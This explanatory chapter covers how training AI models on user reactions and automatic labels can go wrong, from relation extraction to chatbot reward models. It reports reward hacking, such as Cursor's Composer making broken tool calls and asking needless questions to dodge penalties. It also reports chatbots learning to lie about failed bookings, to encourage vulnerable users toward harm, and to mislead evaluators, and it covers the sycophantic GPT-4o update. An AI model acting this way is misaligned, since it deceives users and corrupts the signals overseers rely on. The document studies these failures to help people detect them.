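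Twitter's algorithm passed a check of this kind. It ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and in live tests people spent more time on the platform. Engagement and time spent agreed, but neither showed that users did not want the political tweets. Milli and colleagues discovered that by asking them. Hearts and return visits could also agree because users liked a chatbot that flattered them, or because the chatbot had learned to manipulate them into approval.

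The conflict isn't inevitable. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. But the platforms know this because they collected those answers. A chatbot developer could also survey users, as when measuring propensity, and have experts check whether the responses were correct.

### What mouse movements add to stated choices

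Chang and colleagues did compare behaviour with stated choices. Each crowdworker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the task. For 695 questions, they had mouse movements, webcam gaze data and the worker's choice between two responses. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the choice from features such as how far the worker had read and how long they had spent on each response.

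They also used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting the stated choice | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
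| Text and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Readers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The mouse was more useful than the webcam, mainly for long responses, because readers had to move the pointer to the text to scroll. Gaze helped with short responses, where the mouse often stayed still. Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions slightly but roughly halved the gain from training. The team suspects the models learned from noise in the webcam data.

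Training on predictions from the mouse data worked better than training on the choices that readers had stated. This doesn't show that mouse data reflects readers' judgements more accurately than their stated choices do, because the predictions came with confidence levels and training gave more weight to the confident ones, which was impossible with the stated choices. But predictions from text alone had the same advantage and brought a gain of only 0.12, so the mouse data must have contributed something too.

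The accuracy of 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%, still higher than with text alone.

These results support the premise that people act on what they prefer, at least while reading. They don't show that the preferences were sound. The team deliberately offered topics that people had heard of but did not know well, and notes that such readers would usually find no obvious errors in the responses. A reader who preferred a response with a confident mistake would have spent just as long on it. The signal was also much weaker without a second response for comparison, and most logs contain only single responses. When the team tried to predict a single response's rating on a scale from 1 to 5, the mouse, gaze and text features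 together explained only about 5% of the variation.

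## Training a model against the labels it can influence

Retraining a policy changes the responses that users see, whereas the Wikipedia text used to train a relation extractor stays the same. Training reinforces responses that the reward model scores too highly, so an error that was rare in the log can become common in the product. Users' reactions to that error then become the next set of labels.

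### How selection multiplies a rare error

Suppose the reward model overrates one feature, such as the needless farewells that Han and colleagues found in Meta's chatbot, and 1% of the policy's responses have it. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses. The reward model picks one with the feature whenever there is one, and the policy learns to write like the winners. If a share s of responses have the feature, the chance that all four lack it is (1 − s)⁴, so the share in the next round is

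1 − (1 − s)⁴

The share rises from 1% to 3.9% after one round, 14.9% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. At the start, the feature appears in only about 2% of comparisons between two random responses, so a test of the reward model on logged responses could easily miss the problem.

The example assumes that the four responses are independent, that every prompt starts with the same 1% share, and that one feature outweighs everything else in the score. It also assumes that the policy copies the winning responses perfectly. Theoretical papers, such as *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), often make this last assumption, but real training copies less exactly. Selection can only increase the share of responses that the policy already produces, so it can't make farewells more common if the policy never writes one.

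*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses a case with weaker selection. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on them. In the paper's model, the chance that a user picks a picture is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If the overrated feature adds 1 to the reward, one round raises the share of pictures with that feature from 1% to about 1.9%, instead of 3.9%.

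The slower growth still leads to the same result. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model trains repeatedly on only the selected samples, its average reward approaches the highest level the starting model could reach, and the differences in reward between its outputs disappear. If the reward contains an error, the model ends up producing the outputs that score highest under that flawed reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* finds that a model can keep its variety if the selections reflect several conflicting preferences, but this helps little when everybody overrates the same feature.

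The error doesn't have to be a recognisable feature, either. Each response's score can be treated as its quality plus an error. If the two are independent and have the same distribution, then on average half of the highest-scoring response's lead over a typical response is error. Choosing from more responses increases both the lead and the error in it.

### What a penalty for drift changes

Developers usually limit these effects with the KL penalty. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of selection give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty weight β of 1/t. Adding rounds without a penalty is therefore like weakening the penalty.

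The effect of repeated training depends on which model the penalty measures drift from. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of a feature that adds g to the score by e^(g/β). With g = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, which raises the share of responses with the feature from 1% to 6.9%. The share stays at 6.9% if later rounds still measure drift from the starting model, but the odds are multiplied by another 7.4 every round if each round measures drift from the latest model.

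| Share of responses with the feature | Best of four, no penalty | Penalty for leaving the starting model | Penalty for leaving the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 3.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| After round 2 | 14.9% | 6.9% | 36% |
| After round 3 | 47% | 6.9% | 80% |
| After round 4 | 92% | 6.9% | 97% |

The first column rests on different assumptions from the other two, so the columns are useful for comparing whether growth stops, not how fast it starts. The penalty also limits improvements in the same way as errors. A better way of answering that adds 1 to the score and starts at 1% would also stop at 6.9%.

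Another option is to keep mixing in data from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this limits how far the policy can drift, but the limit may still allow a lot of drift. In the best-of-four example, the share of responses with the feature levels off at about 46% if half of each round's training data comes from the starting model, and at about 7% if three quarters does.

### Fresh labels for the new responses

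A developer can also collect labels on the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If the reward model overrated farewells because they appeared only at the end of happy conversations in its training data, the new data will include farewells in other places.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators, and much smaller reward models were trained to reproduce its choices. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The small reward models became harder to exploit, especially when the team kept the data from all earlier rounds instead of training only on the newest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method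 the team tried.

This is encouraging, but the large model that supplied the labels was also the standard for success, so the labels were correct by definition. Fresh labels from users can correct a reward model's wrong predictions of what users will reward, but not users' own errors of judgement. New data would probably have helped with Meta's farewells, since someone who has just said hello has little reason to react to a goodbye with a heart. It would not help with a convincing factual mistake, because users would reward the mistake again.

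### How Composer avoided bad labels

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported training Composer, Cursor's coding agent, on users' reactions, with new versions as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The team gives no baseline rates or margins of error, so the size of the gains is hard to judge, but all three measures improved.

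Composer also learned during training to avoid bad labels. It calls tools that read files or run commands, and the team originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded instead of being labeled bad.

For example, suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the data, so it is never penalized. Training on each failed attempt makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, some other output has to become more likely, and training never discouraged broken calls.

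Users may well have complained about the broken calls, but their complaints never reached the training data. The policy's own output determined whether there would be a label, whereas with copying and hearts, labels go missing because of users' habits. The team fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

The second gap was harder to close. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a response without an edit couldn't earn a penalty for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The team couldn't penalise every question, because it wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged questions as they became more common, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

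Meta's policy, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions. This difference probably comes from the labels rather than from what each product's users needed. Asking a question tended to postpone the closing heart in Meta's product, while in Cursor's it avoided a penalty.

A reward of zero for doing nothing can also be deliberate, as it is for Cursor's Tab. Jackson and colleagues report that the Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected. Making no suggestion suits Tab because the programmer can keep typing, whereas a Composer user has asked for something and is waiting for it.

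### Do users expose the cheating?

The Composer team argues that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts that score. Real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. The team also argues that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

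The team is right that simulated environments have this problem, and Cursor reports that its later model, Composer 2.5, found unexpected reward hacks in synthetic tasks scored by automated tests. But the team's reply holds only if users notice the fault and the developer records their reaction. The developer did not record users' reactions to the broken tool calls, and the team's own monitoring caught the problem with the clarifying questions, so neither case is evidence that the reward corrects itself.

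The first condition can fail too, even in programming. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters and asked people to check the models' work. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

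For question answering, the team used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgements of similar answers. For programming, it gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
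|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more correct, but evaluators were more likely to accept their wrong work, by 18 percentage points for programs and about 24 for answers. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed others.

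Unlike these evaluators, a Cursor user knows the project, has more than ten minutes, and has to live with any bugs. But nobody pays users to check each edit carefully. Scientific American reports that DORA, a research programme on software development, found that greater use of AI is associated with more code being rolled back or patched after release. This is a correlation and doesn't concern Composer in particular. Still, some faults appear only after release, while Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

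Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings can help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot with simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, with more utility the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised customers' satisfaction, but their utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did.

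The team then showed customers a simulated outcome of their purchase before asking for a rating. Utility rose to a positive value during training, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Seeing the outcome lets customers rate the television they would receive instead of the expectations a false claim had raised. Checking later whether an edit is still in the code works similarly, provided any fault in it has been discovered by then.

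*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that real users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to look for signs that the conversation had left the user worse off. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which they often regretted.

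The second result is partly an artifact of the method, which often relied on expressions of regret to find those conversations. Ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. The pattern still fits the objection to the Composer team's reply. Users penalize harm they notice, and a person who has just come to believe something false has no reason to complain.

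### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when a few users reward harmful responses. The work is from 2024 and used small models, but its design is still a useful guide to the problem.

The team started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. They used other language models to simulate users and rate the model's responses. They then trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

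In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. As with Composer's broken calls, the user had less information than the policy, but here the false message received a positive label instead of no label.

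In another setting, users told an AI therapist about a harmful temptation, such as a wish to return to drugs. The team made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The policy learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice. This strategy earns the most reward because it pleases everyone, whereas encouraging all users would displease 98% of them. Averages can easily hide this behavior. The trained policy scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

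The obvious defences worked poorly. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training examples. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it made the behaviour subtler. The filter removed the lies, and the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That response passed the filter and still earned better ratings than admitting the error. The filter had changed which mistakes in the labels the policy could exploit, and the policy learned to exploit one that remained.

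The simulation shows that a policy can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit users who reward harm, provided they exist and the policy can recognise them, but not how many real users are like this. The team told the simulated users how to react, and described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent in the background information the policy saw, though the policy still learned to target them without an explicit description. In most settings, the simulated users were also the same model as the original policy, so their ratings may have had quirks that people don't share.

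Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users and say that repeatedly releasing such models to people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of people give this kind of feedback, and they cite the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study as support. That study supports the claim that training can make errors more convincing to people, but it doesn't test whether a policy singles out vulnerable people.

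Later simulations found similar effects, though they were smaller in at least one case. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models won over more of them but also made more false claims. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used the AI therapist setting again and fine-tuned a model on the conversations that simulated users rated highest. The original model scored 26.9 on a general test of deception, where higher is worse. After fine-tuning, the score was 27.9 with no biased users, 30.5 with 10% biased and 28.8 with 20% biased, so the differences at these low levels may be mostly noise. The effect was clearer when every user was biased, which raised the score to 36.5.

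The ratings from real users in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that some people reward responses that mislead them. The paper also tested a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 prompts designed to invite responses that could undermine a user's own judgement, such as telling the user what to do in a personal dilemma. Claude wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Choosing responses this way barely changed the share that could undermine the user's judgement. A reward model trained with broader goals therefore doesn't have to copy the bias in users' ratings, though this one didn't correct it either.

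### When the policy changes its users

Even if every label is sincere, the people giving them may change. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, a simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the chatbot talked them into it, the user enjoyed the experience and rated the chatbot's later responses more highly. The team calls this setup unrealistic, but it isolates how a policy can earn better labels by changing what the user does before the next rating.

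Real conversations can move in a similar direction. *Who's in Charge?* flagged Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, and most of them became more extreme as they went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude agreed, and the user used the answer to support a larger claim. A cautious reply may look worse to that user late in the conversation than it would have at the start, so the same response could get a different label.

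The mix of users can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 500 users like flattery and 500 dislike it, and the policy starts to flatter everyone. If 10% of those who dislike it leave each month and the others stay, about 141 of them remain after a year. The share of users who like flattery has then risen from 50% to 78%. A reward model trained on the new log would score flattery higher than before, and the next policy would flatter more. The developer might notice that over a third of the original users had left, but new users could hide the loss.

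These effects are difficult to tell apart in real data. In the ratings that Claude users gave between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with signs of risk increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it continued for months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the models may have attracted different users. More capable models may also have left fewer simple failures to complain about, so other conversations made up more of the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* can't separate these explanations, partly because it examined each conversation on its own. Separating them would require following the same people over time, including those who stopped giving ratings.

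## Evaluation that relies on the same labels

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts a part of the log they set aside. A model that has learned the labels' mistakes will do well on this test, because the part set aside contains the same mistakes. For this reason, Han and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 shows that the heart model predicts hearts, but not whether it predicts quality.

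Researchers in relation extraction ran into the problem early, because they often tested their systems against the same database they had used to label the training data.

### Scoring against held-out facts

Mintz and colleagues tested their system in two ways. For the held-out test, they trained it on about 900,000 Freebase facts, half of their set, and compared its extractions with the other half. For the human test, they trained it on all the facts and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge samples of its extractions.

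The held-out test takes little effort, but the survey *Neural relation extraction* (2020) points out that it counts a new fact as an error if Freebase doesn't list it. The test therefore penalizes a system for finding missing facts, even when it was built to do that. Mintz and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended the held-out test only as a rough measure, useful for choosing settings.

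Even when used only to compare settings, the two tests gave different results. In the held-out test, combining word features with grammatical features gave substantially higher precision at most levels of recall than using either kind alone. In the human test, average precision among the top 1,000 extractions for each relation was 67% with both kinds or with words alone, and 68% with grammar alone. The human test covered only ten relations, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer who saw only the held-out test would have been much more confident that combining the features helped.

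If everything in the database is true, and it lists a share c of the correct facts that a system finds, then

measured precision = c × true precision

This has the same form as Elkan and Noto's equation for copying, and the same condition applies. If c is the same for every system, the test understates precision but ranks the systems correctly. Suppose instead one system finds facts about obscure people and is right 90% of the time, but the database lists only 30% of its correct facts. Its measured precision is 27%. Another system finds facts about celebrities and is right 70% of the time, and the database lists 80% of its correct facts. Its measured precision is 56%, so it appears twice as precise as the first.

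Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Active Testing*, compared the two kinds of test on the 300 extractions from New York Times articles that one system was most confident about. Precision was 69% by the held-out labels and 91% by human judgement. That is 93 errors against 27, so at least 66 of the extractions that the held-out test counted as errors were correct.

### How hand-checked labels changed the ranking

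Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, built a larger test set from the same articles. Four annotators read each of 9,744 sentences without seeing the automatic label. The automatic labels were wrong for 53% of the pairs of names. This rate is higher than in the test data as a whole because the team deliberately included 5,000 sentences that had no relation according to the database but that a language model predicted to express one.

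The team then scored the same systems against both sets of labels. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for five of them, as a percentage. The two test sets differ in size and difficulty, so only the order within each column is informative.

| System | Held-out labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, a simple neural network | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| BGWA, which weights words and sentences | 31.0 | 47.8 |
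| PCNN with attention over sentences | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| RL-DSRE, which learns to filter out bad training sentences | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| RESIDE, which uses extra information about names and relations | 33.4 | 35.8 |

RESIDE ranked first on the held-out labels but last on the human labels, well behind the simple network. Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE and BGWA relied too much on the types of the two names. If one name is a person and the other a city, "place of birth" is a reasonable guess at what the database lists, whatever the sentence is about.

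BERT, a pre-trained language model, made a similar mistake. It extracted Vienna as Arthur Schnitzler's birthplace from a sentence about a story he had set there. The sentence doesn't support this, but Schnitzler was born in Vienna, so a test against the database counts the extraction as correct. BERT still had the best overall score on the human labels. But among the most confident extractions, one version of BERT did better than PCNN with attention on the held-out labels and significantly worse than it on the human labels.

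A reward model can score better than it should in the same way. The heart model may have done so by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts.

Rankings don't always change this much. Li and colleagues re-evaluated eight systems with a method that combines automatic labels and human checks, and found that the order stayed almost the same except for two of them. However, their method assumes that a label's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on the system's score, so it is poorly suited to catching a system that has learned the labels' mistakes, as RESIDE seems to have done.

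### Checkers who see the automatic label

A cheaper option is to show people the automatic labels and ask them to correct the errors. For DocRED, a widely used collection of Wikipedia articles for relation extraction, annotators received suggestions from a database and an existing extraction model, and had to remove false facts and add missing ones.

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts label 96 of these articles again without suggestions. The suggestions had covered 1,167 of the 3,308 facts in the articles, and the original annotators had added only 47 of the other 2,141. Finding a missing fact meant checking hundreds of pairs of names, which took much more work than approving a suggestion.

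The incomplete labels distorted the test scores in two directions. The table shows the results of one system, ATLOP, on the 96 articles.

| Labels used for the test | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions corrected by annotators | 66.3% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Labels made from scratch | 90.3% | 29.5% | 44.5% |

ATLOP's extractions were more accurate than the original labels indicated, but the share of facts it found was only half as large. Its training data had the same gaps as the original test labels, so the original test couldn't reveal them. The systems that Huang and colleagues tested were almost twice as likely to find a fact if it involved a common type of relation, which the database also covered better.

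*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) later added missing facts to 4,053 of the articles. Systems trained and tested on the new version scored about 13 points higher. The training and test data both changed, so the gain doesn't measure how much the systems improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers can run live tests with users, but those tests may have the same bias as the training labels. OpenAI encountered this when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

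The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". It did not blame the ratings alone and gave no results for the update without them, so their share of the effect is unclear.

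Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test that compared versions using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The developer therefore used thumbs ratings in both training and testing. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of plain responses and 3% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering responses from 10% to 40%. The thumbs-up rate rises from 2.1% to 2.4%, a gain of 14%, even if the answers are no better. Testing with more users would make the developer more certain of the gain but wouldn't show what caused it.

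Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and, as one remedy, would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If the employees are right, tracking daily return visits would not have exposed the problem, at least over the length of the test.

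Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to over-the-top validation and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put more weight on users' positive reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

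Users were also among the first to complain publicly after the release, so their reactions did contain the information OpenAI needed. But users can describe flattery only in written complaints, not through an average of thumbs ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good.

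To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. OpenAI measured this on a random sample of responses, which avoids relying on the few users who leave ratings. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for the training reward and for measuring the improvement. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the grader detects.

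### The dispute over written feedback

A test can also be biased against a useful source of labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such bias explains the mixed results Liu and colleagues got from users' written feedback.

Liu and colleagues started with responses that users had objected to, mostly from older and weaker models. They had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one from the user's request alone and one from the request, the old response and the objection. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, it preferred the replacement written with the objection in only 19% of cases when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the objection.

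The difference between 19% and 48% shows how much the result depends on what the judge sees. A judge who sees only a request for a pasta recipe has no reason to prefer a vegan one. Still, 48% is no better than chance. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini saw the weaker model's text when it wrote the replacement with feedback, and may have kept some of the text's faults.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on both kinds of replacement, using each of their two collections of conversations, which gave four comparisons per benchmark. On MTBench, the replacements written with feedback gave better results in three comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, they gave worse results in all four, by about 4 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that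 has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

Some of the noise probably came from the automatic method used to find feedback, not from the users. The team checked this method against fully annotated conversations and found that it had detected only 36% of the feedback, and that 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Many of the training examples may therefore "correct" responses that no user had objected to.

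In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, models fixed more problems when they could see the user's objection. The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the revisions made with and without this feedback, but didn't show it the objection. For real conversations, it usually preferred the revision made without feedback. To check whether this was a mistake, the researchers looked at the decisive cases, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem according to an AI grader. The table shows how often Gemini preferred that revision in these cases.

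| Responses revised | Model that revised them | All cases | Decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged answers | Larger | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Deliberately damaged answers | Smaller | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 35.0% | 54.0% |

The evidence from the damaged answers is fairly strong because people mostly agreed with the grader about which answers the models had fixed. In the larger model's decisive cases, the judge still picked the unfixed answer or called a tie 45% of the time.

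When an answer was damaged in this way and nothing else changed, the judge preferred the original in at least 96% of comparisons. But two revisions of the same answer differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have given too much weight. The judge's own ability to fix the problem also matters. When the larger model acted as judge, it chose the smaller model's fixed answer in 88% of the cases where it could have fixed the problem without feedback, but in 72% of the cases where it needed feedback itself.

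The evidence from real conversations is weaker. The grader saw the objection and checked whether the revision addressed it, which favours a revision written to address it. Users can also be wrong, and doing what they ask may make a response worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the measure as only an approximation for real conversations.

Because the grader agreed only weakly with people on real conversations, it may have wrongly labelled some cases as decisive. This is a particular concern for the larger model, because the table shows that the judge preferred the revision made with feedback in 34.0% of the decisive cases, barely more than the 32.5% across all cases. Either the judge missed real fixes or the grader identified few, and the figures are consistent with both. For the smaller model, the rate was 19 points higher in the decisive cases than across all cases, so the grader was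 probably detecting something real there.

The result also covers only the 47.9% of feedback that a model judged relevant to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer judged 86% of the model's decisions correct and 7% incorrect, and lacked the expertise to assess the rest. This filter removes much of the concern about vegan recipes, but not for a developer who trains on all the feedback.

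Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a judge who can't see an objection may miss a real improvement, so the 19% in the earlier study is poor evidence against feedback. Their argument explains the 48% less well, because that judge did see the objection. They also trained no models, so the lower WildBench scores remain a reason to doubt that training on written feedback helps with detailed requests. A bias towards style in the benchmark's AI judge might explain part of the decline, but nobody has tested this.

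### Designing an independent check

A developer can avoid these problems by having people judge a small sample of responses without seeing what the log recorded, such as whether a user copied a response or gave it a heart. Judges who see the log may rely on it, just as DocRED's annotators rarely looked beyond the labels they were shown.

Written objections are harder to handle because they can bias a judge but may also explain what the user wanted. One solution is to have the judge rate the response before seeing the user's next message, and again after. If the second rating is lower, the developer can check whether the response was wrong or the request was unclear.

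As with clean training data, a random sample is likely to contain too few of the responses whose labels are most suspect. Refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat responses that Liu and colleagues examined. Suppose refusals are 1% of a log and a reward model scores 40% of them correctly. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about ten refusals, and an estimate of the model's accuracy on refusals would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. With 200 refusals, it would typically be off by about 3.5 points.

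Sampling more refusals requires a correction when the developer calculates overall accuracy. If the model is right about 90% of the other responses, a sample of 200 refusals and 800 other responses gives an accuracy of 80%. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives the correct figure:

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.5%

The developer should report the 40% separately, because it almost disappears in the average.

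The failures described in earlier sections suggest which groups to include.

| Responses to sample | Why the log may mislead | What to ask the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Users complain about justified ones | Was refusing right? |
| Answers that agree with or correct a user's claim | Users prefer agreement | Is the claim valid? |
| Harmful requests followed by praise | Users praise the chatbot for complying | Should it have complied? |
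| Farewells and clarifying questions | Their place in the conversation affects reactions | Were they appropriate at that point? |
| Factual answers | Users may not notice mistakes | Is the answer correct? |
| Responses with no reaction | Satisfied users often do nothing | Was the response good? |

The third row reflects a pattern Liu and colleagues noticed in LMSYS. Many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get around the model's safety training, with users encouraging it to continue.

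An automatic method can help choose the remaining items to check. Li and colleagues estimate the probability p that each extraction is correct, and send people the ones with the largest p(1 − p). Checking an item with a p of 0.5 should change the estimated precision about five times as much as checking one with a p of 0.95. They started with all the pairs that the database linked and 150 hand-checked pairs that it didn't link, then had people check 100 more. This closed between 65% and 82% of the gap between the held-out and human estimates of precision.

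The method should not choose the whole sample, however. If users complain about refusals and the reward model has learned to give refusals low scores, the label and the score agree. The method will then classify the refusals as bad with high confidence and won't send them to a person. A developer needs to choose suspect groups by hand and add a random sample in case there are problems nobody has thought of.

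Human judges also need enough time and knowledge. Huang and colleagues' experts spent about half an hour on each article. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare whole revisions, but the responses were too long and the topics too varied for reliable judgements. Narrow questions, such as whether a formula works, are easier to answer and to assign to someone with the right expertise. Having two people judge some of the same items shows how far to trust the answers.

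A developer should include responses from the new policy as well as the old one in the sample, because training may have introduced faults that the old log doesn't contain. The sample also has to stay separate from any clean data used for training or choosing settings. Gao and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had tuned their systems on the test set, which inflates the results. The developer should decide before seeing the results how bad they would have to be to stop a release, so that the release doesn't go ahead just because the new policy was popular in an A/B test.
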